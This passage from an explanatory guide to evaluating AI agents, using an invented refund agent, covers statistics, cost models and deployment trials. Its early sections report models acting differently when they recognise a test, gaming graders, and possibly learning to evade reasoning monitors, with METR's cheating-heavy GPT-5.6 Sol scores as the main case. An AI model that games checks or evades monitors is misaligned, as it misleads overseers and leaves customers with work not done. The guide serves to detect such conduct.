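A system may also behave differently because something in the task reveals that it is being tested. A refund agent might check every payment more carefully during the evaluation than in real use.

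There is less evidence about models acting differently when they recognize a test than about reward hacking. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. However, a model can refer to a test in its reasoning without acting differently, and METR doesn't estimate any effect on the scores. METR also explains why the problem could get worse. If a later model shows far fewer signs of misbehavior, it may have improved, or training may have made it better at avoiding detection. Mazeika is similarly concerned that a model trained with monitors that watch for cheating may learn to evade them.

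The retailer can check whether signs of a test change the agent's behavior by running the same requests in two forms. One would have obvious signs of a test, such as customers called Test User and a database with only a few dozen orders, and the other would look as much like ordinary work as possible. If the agent follows the policy much more often in the first form, its test score is probably too high. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the realistic form may contain clues the retailer has overlooked.

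### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator that finds gaming still has to decide how to score the affected runs. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on that decision. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

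| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behavior. The interval for discarded runs extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

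Time horizons are especially sensitive to how cheating runs are treated. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The longest tasks strongly influence where that happens. If cheating runs on those tasks count as successes, the curve may not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task in the test. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks.

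A simpler invented case shows the same problem on an ordinary test. Out of 100 requests, the refund agent handles 60 properly, gets 20 wrong and passes the other 20 by gaming the grader. Its score is 60% if gaming counts as failure, 75% if the retailer discards the gamed cases (60 out of 80), and 80% if gaming counts as success. A system is probably more likely to game the tasks it can't do, so discarding those cases would make the test easier.

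An employer should normally count gaming as failure, because the work has not been done. Gaming is often worse than an ordinary failure, since a refund that the agent has falsely marked as paid may go unnoticed until the customer complains. The retailer should therefore also report the number of gamed cases separately. A researcher who wants to know the most a model could do has a better reason to exclude those runs, since cheating on a task does not prove that the model couldn't have completed it. The best solution for both is to fix the fault and rerun the affected tasks.

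Counting a shortcut as success makes sense only if the employer would accept it at work. Suppose the agent settles a dispute by reading a courier's public tracking page when the grader expected it to use only the order file. If the instructions did not forbid this, the agent has arguably found a good way to do the job. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows, so the instructions must make clear what is disallowed. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

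Before the test, the retailer should settle the definition, the scoring rule, and who will decide doubtful cases, just as it should settle the weights on different criteria. Otherwise, a manager in the invented case could report 80% or 60% depending on whether he or she favors the agent.

### Checks that can reveal gaming

A transcript records what a system did during a run and sometimes includes its written reasoning. The retailer should read transcripts of successes as well as failures, because gaming is most likely to appear among the successes. It can start with surprising successes, such as a correct decision on a late return when the agent never looked up the delivery date.

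An automated monitor can help check a model's written reasoning for signs of gaming. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models had clues to the answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to detect that use. Simple shortcuts that require no written reasoning may be harder to detect. Written reasoning may also become less informative if a developer penalizes suspicious statements in training, since the model could learn to leave them out. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had not done this.

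Another check is to compare results on public tasks with results on held-out tasks, which the evaluator keeps from developers and the public. Sun and colleagues released only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in Agents' Last Exam for this reason. Suppose the retailer had given suppliers 100 past requests to practice on and kept another 100 to itself. An agent gets 80 of the public ones right and 62 of the held-out ones, a gap of 18 points. The standard error of the gap is

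√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The gap is almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 30 points.

That suggests contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. The retailer can make them equally hard, apart from chance differences, by drawing all 200 requests together and splitting them at random. If it has already chosen the sets differently, it can have staff who have seen neither set complete both. Suppose the staff get 85 of the public requests right and 75 of the held-out ones. Their 10-point gap suggests that the held-out requests are harder, and leaves only 8 of the agent's 18 points unexplained. The standard error of that remainder is 8.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A small gap does not rule out gaming either, because an agent that games the grader may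 do so equally well on both sets.

Re-marking a random sample of passes by hand can catch undeserved ones. Staff should check the actual payments and messages rather than rely on the agent's summary. If they check 30 passes and find nothing wrong, the true share of undeserved passes could still be as high as about 10%, so a larger sample is worthwhile where errors are expensive. As when checking a model judge, the retailer should take a separate sample for each supplier.

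Finally, the retailer should limit and log submissions. Suppliers can use the practice requests as often as they like, but each should get only one scored attempt on the held-out set, unless a technical fault spoils it. The log should record every attempt, even abandoned ones, and the exact version that ran. If the retailer allows several attempts, it should report how many each supplier made and test the chosen version again on requests that no supplier has tried.

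## Calculating uncertainty, consistency and cost

Once the retailer has marked the runs and dealt with any gaming, it has a list of the agent's successes and failures on 200 old requests. The retailer still has to work out how well the agent will handle future requests, whether the agent is better than a rival, and whether using it will save money.

### How far off the score could be

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 170 of 200 requests drawn at random, or 85%. A different 200 requests would probably have given a slightly different score. If *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of cases, the standard error is

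√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 80% to 90%. With 50 cases and the same success rate, it would run from about 75% to 95%. Halving the width takes four times as many cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

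If the retailer uses the sample described earlier, with 60 simple refunds, 60 partial or late refunds and 80 disputes, it has to weight the errors as well as the scores:

standard error = √(Σ *w*ₖ²*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/*n*ₖ).

With the earlier success rates of 95%, 80% and 50%, the overall rate is 87.5%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The monthly loss, calculated the same way, is $119,500, give or take about $24,000. That margin assumes the retailer has estimated the cost of each error correctly. The loss is much less certain than the success rate because most of it comes from disputes, and the test includes only 80 disputes.

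These intervals cover only random variation in which cases came up and how the agent handled them. If graders consistently pass bad work, or the sample leaves out the busy season, the score will be wrong but the interval will be no wider.

### Why related cases count for less

The standard error formula assumes that the cases are independent. But 40 of the 200 requests might concern the same batch of badly made shoes, and an agent that misreads the policy for one pair will probably misread it for the rest.

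Miller compared two ways of calculating the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula gave 0.44 points. A clustered standard error, which allows for the links between questions on the same passage, was 1.34 points, about three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the usual one.

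If related cases come in groups of *m* and the correlation between results in a group is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). If the retailer's 200 requests came in 50 groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen from 80–90% to about 77–93%. With a correlation of 1, the 200 requests would give the retailer no more information than 50 independent requests.

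Repeated runs of the same task are also correlated. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, which makes 3,840 runs per agent. If those runs were independent, Gemini 3 Flash's score of 24.0% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The researchers correctly resampled whole tasks instead and got a margin of 3.3 points. Even that may be too small, because the tasks share 33 simulated projects and an agent that misunderstands a project could fail several of its tasks.

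Such mistakes appear to be common. Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If that were true of the refund test, a margin of 5 points should be 8 to 12. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, reports that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

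*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that a score can estimate either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The retailer has already paid out on the 200 old requests, so it wants the generalized figure.

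NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. In a trial on 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it relies on more assumptions.

Running each case several times reduces the error from variation between runs, but not from variation between cases. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. A second run of every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance. Adding new cases is therefore usually better than repeating runs, unless preparing an answer key for each one is expensive.

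### Comparing two agents on the same cases

Now suppose two suppliers' agents handle the same 200 requests. Agent A succeeds on 170 and agent B on 160.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 150 | 20 |
| A fails | 10 | 20 |

An unpaired test uses only the two totals. It divides the 5-point difference by its standard error:

*z* = 0.05 / √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 1.3.

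This ignores the fact that both agents found many of the same requests easy or hard. A paired test looks only at the 30 requests on which they differed. If the agents were equally good, those requests should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test gives

*z* = (20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) = 1.8.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, so neither test establishes that A is better. But the paired test gives stronger evidence from the same data. If the agents were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time under the paired test, compared with 19% under the unpaired test.

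The paired 95% interval for A's lead is −0.3 to 10.3 points. If an average error costs $96, as in the earlier figures, A would save the retailer about $48,000 a month, with an interval from a $3,000 loss to a $99,000 saving. On this evidence, the retailer should choose A if the agents cost the same, but B if A costs $60,000 a month more.

The retailer can also work out beforehand how many cases it needs. With this much disagreement between the agents, Miller's formula gives about 460 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. Averaging several runs per case can reduce that number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a test of 164 programming problems, where the standard error of a score near 50% is about 4 points. Pairing the results and averaging over runs reduces the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

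A paired test needs results from both systems on every case. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks from Fable's score because a fallback model had replaced Fable on them. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test and could change the lead by several points if they were unusually easy or hard. Comparing both models on the 113 shared tasks would remove this mismatch.

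Comparing many systems also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Eight agents make 28 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.4 false differences even if all eight agents were equally good. Vidgen and colleagues corrected for this and found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%), although both were significantly better than the other six.

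### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same requests every time or different ones at random. Evaluators can find out by running each case *k* times and counting how often the agent succeeds at least once (often written pass@*k*) and how often it succeeds every time (pass^*k*). If *p*ᵢ is the chance of success on case *i* and attempts are independent, the two measures are the averages over all cases of

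1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ and *p*ᵢᵏ.

If the refund agent has an 85% chance of success each time it attempts any request, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same request is 0.85⁸, or 27%, and it is almost certain to succeed at least once. If it always fails on 15% of requests and always succeeds on the rest, the chance of succeeding every time and the chance of succeeding at least once are both 85% for a randomly chosen request.

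Each agent would make about 1,500 errors in 10,000 requests, but the retailer should manage them differently. The second agent always fails the same requests, so running it twice would catch no errors, but staff can learn which requests those are and handle them themselves. The first agent's errors vary between runs, so the retailer could run every request twice before paying and send disagreements to staff. If the agent only had to approve or refuse each refund, staff would receive about 2,550 requests and only about 225 errors would go undetected.

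Real agents fall between these extremes. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of single attempts. Over eight attempts, it passed 36.7% of tasks at least once: 13.4% every time and 23.3% only some of the time. It failed the other 63.3% every time. If it had a 24% chance on every task, it would have passed about 89% of them at least once and almost none every time. Much of its failure was therefore predictable, but it passed all eight attempts on only about a third of the tasks it passed at least once. GPT-5.2 passed more tasks at least once (40.0%) but fewer every time (11.0%).

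More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how many attempts it got right on the other questions, so a buyer needs both figures.

The interest in repeated success with agents goes back at least to 2024, when the designers of τ-bench used pass^*k* to measure consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, returned to it with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors, out of 50, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. They measured the consistency of outcomes as the average of

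(2*p*ᵢ − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.49 if it succeeds 85% of the time. Because an agent that never succeeds gets a perfect score, evaluators need to report the score alongside the success rate.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Besides consistency, this measure included how well agents coped with changes and predicted their own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each test, and 26 tasks is a small sample, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the ranking of individual models.

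In one study, most agents coped well when a tool failed or returned data in a new format, but some were still sensitive to how a request was worded. The retailer can check for this cheaply by sending the agent the same request worded in several ways, such as "I want my money back" and "please refund this order".

The agent's confidence scores could also help the retailer decide which requests to check, if the scores were lower for the decisions the agent gets wrong. This is called discrimination, and a well-calibrated agent can lack it. For example, an agent that reports 85% confidence in every decision and is right 85% of the time is well calibrated, but its scores don't show which decisions are more likely to be wrong. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so the retailer should test for it before letting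 the agent decide which requests to pass to staff.

### Counting errors by severity

Two agents with the same success rate can cause very different losses. Suppose each handles 200 cases and makes 30 mistakes, a success rate of 85%. If each of the first agent's mistakes costs $20 to fix, its errors cost $600 in total. If 28 of the second agent's mistakes also cost $20 each, but the other two are $2,000 payments on fraudulent claims, its errors cost $4,560.

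The retailer should therefore have graders record the severity of each error, and use a separate cost for each severity level when it estimates the monthly loss. The most expensive errors are often the rarest, so their frequency is the least certain. Two errors in 200 is a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or from 12 to about 360 errors a month.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that about 26% of GPT-5's losing GDPval answers were "bad", meaning unfit for use, and that experts called roughly another 3% catastrophic. GPT-5 lost no more than 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic answers made up less than 2% of all its answers. That may still be too many for a system that handles thousands of requests. An error that occurs in 1% of cases has a 13% chance of never appearing in a test of 200, so the retailer has to keep looking for rare errors in live work.

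Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, they used a model to identify broken rules and grade the harm as low, medium or high. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### When using an agent saves money

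The price of a single attempt is a poor guide to the cost of finished work. GitLab, a company that makes software for developers, found that GPT-6 Astra used 42.7% fewer tokens (the units of text that determine the price) per run than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra "completed" every task, meaning that every run returned something, but only 63.3% of its changes passed the tests, compared with 76.7% for Sol. Astra therefore used only 31% fewer tokens per successful change, and that doesn't include the work of dealing with its extra failures. GitLab does not give the number of tasks, but the percentages fit 19 and 23 successes out of 30. In a test that small, a difference of four could easily be chance.

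Patwardhan and colleagues included the cost of failures in a simple model of GDPval work. A professional has the AI do a task, reviews the result, and does the work personally if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the cost of running the AI, *R* the cost of review, *H* the cost of the human work and *w* the AI's win rate, then

expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

The professional always pays for the AI and the review, and pays for the human work only when the AI fails. Using the AI saves money if this total is less than *H*, which means

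*w* > (*M* + *R*)/*H*.

Review cost $86 on average and the human work $361. If we ignore the AI's own cost, *w* must exceed 86/361, or about 24%, for using the AI to save money. Review took 109 minutes and the human work 404, so *w* must exceed about 27% for it to save time.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and took about 4.5 minutes per task, which makes it 90 times as fast as a professional if nobody checks its work. With review and repeated work, the expected time is

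4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

and 404/360 is an improvement of only 1.12 times. The corresponding improvement in cost is 1.18 times, compared with 474 times without review. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, made the work slower and more expensive.

The paper also considers a professional who keeps asking the AI until it produces acceptable work. The expected time in minutes then approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, and GPT-5's speed improvement rises to 1.39 times. This assumes that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 fails some tasks every time, as agents did on APEX-Agents, the professional would spend time on repeated reviews without getting acceptable work. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the calculation underestimates the AI's benefit, since professionals would improve their instructions and review later attempts faster. Either effect could be larger, depending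 on the task, so an employer should limit the number of attempts.

### What the cost model leaves out

The cost model assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the costs of catastrophic mistakes and of setting up the system. Each of these makes the AI look cheaper than it is.

Other simplifications have the opposite effect. Human work often needs review too, but the model doesn't count that review. The model also assumes that the professional starts over after the AI fails, although correcting the AI's draft might take much less time. Finally, it counts the AI's work as a win only if it is better than the professional's, although equally good work would save just as much effort.

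The human times are also uncertain, because professionals estimated them. On a sample of APEX-Agents tasks, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours for work that actually took 1.37 hours. If GDPval's professionals overestimated by the same proportion, the work took about 326 minutes instead of 404. The win rate needed to save time would then rise from 27% to 33%, and GPT-5's speed improvement would fall from 1.12 times to about 1.04 times.

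All these figures date from 2025, and win rates have risen a great deal since. Overchat AI, a website that offers access to GPT-5.2, says the model beat or tied with professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*, GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, at less than 1% of the cost. GPT-5.4's rate, mentioned earlier, was 83%. The table applies the cost model to these rates, counting ties as acceptable work. Every row after the first uses GPT-5.2's speed and cost and the 2025 review figures.

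| Share of work accepted | Speed improvement | Cost improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5, as reported) | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |
| 71% (GPT-5.2) | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 83% (GPT-5.4) | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |

Even a perfect AI would make the work only 2.8 times as fast if a person still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Once most of the work is acceptable, faster review can matter more than a better win rate.

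More recent results are harder to put into the formula. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, the company's internal successor to the test, but the formula requires the share of work that people would accept, not a gain in points.

Running the AI can also now cost enough to matter. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $51 per task on GDPx. At that price, an AI doing GDPval's tasks would need a win rate of 38%, instead of 24%, to save money. Cheaper models may avoid the problem. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) puts the average cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index at $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

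### Deciding which refunds to check

The retailer can use the same reasoning to decide which of the agent's decisions staff should check. If staff earn $24 an hour and take two minutes to check a decision and six to redo a wrong one, a check costs $0.80 and a correction costs $2.40.

An error on a partial or late refund costs $40, so catching one saves $37.60. The agent gets 20% of these refunds wrong, so a check is worth up to $7.52. Checking pays as long as staff catch more than about one error in nine. The 95% interval for the error rate, based on 12 errors in 60 cases, is about 12% to 32%. At 12%, checking still pays if staff catch at least one error in five.

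An error on a simple refund costs only $10, so catching one saves $7.60. At an error rate of 5%, a check is worth at most $0.38, less than half its cost. But the 5% comes from only three errors in 60 cases, and the interval runs from about 2% to 14%. If staff caught every error, checking would pay for itself at any error rate above 10.5%, which is within that interval. The retailer should therefore test more simple refunds before it stops checking them. If the agent got 10 wrong out of 200, the interval would shrink to about 3% to 9%, and the retailer could stop checking.

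## Measuring performance on the job

A test on past requests doesn't show what happens after the customer receives a decision. The customer may write back, complain, or tell friends which message reliably gets a refund. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers a result from responsibilities that stay open afterwards. Refund requests often stay open because a customer who received the wrong amount can return a week later. The retailer can find out how the agent handles such follow-up by giving it more freedom in stages.

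### From silent running to full use

| Stage | What the agent does | What the retailer can learn for the first time | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records a decision on each new request while staff do the work | How it handles current requests, with new products and muddled records | A decision that would have caused a serious breach, such as paying a stranger |
| Approval | Drafts a decision for an employee to approve, correct or reject | How long checking takes and how many errors staff notice | Staff miss too many errors, or checking takes longer than doing the work |
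| Limited trial | Acts alone on a random share of requests | How customers respond, compared with customers served by staff | Any serious breach, or clearly more reopened cases |
| Live work with random audits | Acts alone on all the work the retailer has given it | Rare errors, and customers who learn to exploit it | An error rate or loss above a limit set in advance |

During silent running, a disagreement between the agent and an employee does not show which of them was wrong, so graders should mark both decisions without knowing who made them. This stage also cannot test a conversation, because the customer never sees the questions the agent would have asked, such as a request for a photograph of the damage.

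The retailer can use the approval stage to test whether the staff's checks work. It can plant 50 wrong drafts in the queue, with the payments blocked, and count how many the staff catch. It should tell them beforehand that the queue will contain such drafts. If they catch 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. The retailer needs this rate to calculate whether checking saves money.

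In the limited trial, a computer should assign requests at random, because staff who choose for themselves may keep the easy cases or pass on the unpleasant ones. It should assign by customer, so that someone who writes twice stays in the same group. If customers reopen 5% of the cases that staff handle, a trial with about 1,100 requests in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8% with the AI. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,100 in each group, more than the retailer receives in a month. The trial may also make staff look better than they normally would, since taking requests off their queue gives them more time for the rest.

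The retailer should set the stopping rules before the trial starts. If it tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, it has about a 19% chance of finding one at some point even when the agent and staff perform equally well. A false alarm that pauses the agent for a few days does little harm. Ending the trial early because the agent looks good is riskier, so the retailer should wait for the planned number of cases before accepting a favourable result.

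### Output counts

The easiest way to measure live work is to count something, such as the number of requests closed. But bad work can raise the count. If an agent closes a request with a vague reply and the customer writes back, the agent can close the same request again, and it is counted twice.

Software companies have used AI workers heavily and keep detailed records of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it. Merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

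AI probably did not cause all of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for what colleagues did in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Two other methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

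The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes rose faster than pull requests in general, which is harder to interpret. The pull request count goes up once when a developer adds a faulty feature and again when someone repairs it, and the company's data could not show whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Spending per pull request on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. The researchers did not measure what the additional code was worth.

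In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work further towards the user. They combined public activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code, with records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

| Measure | Rise after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
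| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions) | 30% |

The first and last figures do not cover quite the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Excluding these agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

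Their explanation is that AI speeds up the early steps while people still do much of the later work, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Let *A* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort at the next step and *Y* the result, all starting at 1. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, then

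*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise *Y* to no more than 1.26. Similarly, a refund agent that drafts three times as many replies would add little if the same two employees had to approve each one.

Pull requests rose by a similar amount in the two studies, so the company that met its target may also have had a much smaller rise in finished products than in pull requests. Neither study can confirm this, because Demirer and colleagues had no data on most companies' internal software. Counting releases also treats them all as equal, though one important release can be worth more than twenty minor ones.

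### Time saved and value gained

Time saved is a better measure than a count, but it can also exaggerate the gain, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

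With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%, while the number of pull requests rises by 100%. The gain in value lies between 33% and 50% as long as people choose their tasks sensibly and know how much AI helps with each.

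People seem to notice some of the difference between working faster and producing more value. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gains in value were 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

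### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial showing that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

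The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown it measured is out of date. Its lesson about self-reports is less dated. If a retailer asks its refund staff how much time the agent saves them, they may confidently say it saves time when it actually slows them down.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several agents at once also found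 it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true time saving was larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that assumptions deliberately favourable to AI could raise the estimated overall speed gain from about 6% to 20%. Even the higher figure is far below the threefold gain in METR's survey, though the survey covered different people and newer tools.

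The retailer's trial is less prone to this problem, because customers supply the requests and a computer can assign them before staff read them. The retailer should still analyse every request in its assigned group, even if the agent passes it to staff. Otherwise the agent's hardest cases would count against the staff.

### Project Vend

Anthropic ran one of the best-documented trials of an AI worker doing a whole job. In early 2025, a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had already tested models on a simulated vending business. The real shop added customers who made requests of the agent, and dealing with them turned out to be the agent's main difficulty.

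Employees persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, then offered them again within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic, which called the agent Claudius, concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

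Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. But the company had changed several things at once. It used newer models, gave the agent better search tools and a customer database, and showed it what each item had cost. It also required the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic thinks this last change was among the most useful, but it did not test the changes separately. The customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier job.

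Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's manager, partly to stop the careless discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item. Anyone who counted only discounts would have seen a success and missed these losses, which the profit figure included. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the manager.

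Profit did not capture everything either. People still delivered goods, stacked shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations, and Anthropic's account does not give a cost for that help. A person also had to approve purchases. One staff member stepped in when the agents were about to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. A weekly profit figure would not have revealed that mistake until much later, if at all.

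Once Anthropic's staff had lost interest in tricking the agent, the company invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try, who also found ways to get free goods. Before its limited trial, the retailer could similarly offer a small prize to anyone outside the refund team who can talk the agent into an undeserved refund.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used AI on a far larger scale. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. It said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time employees. It also claimed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

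In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant but was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

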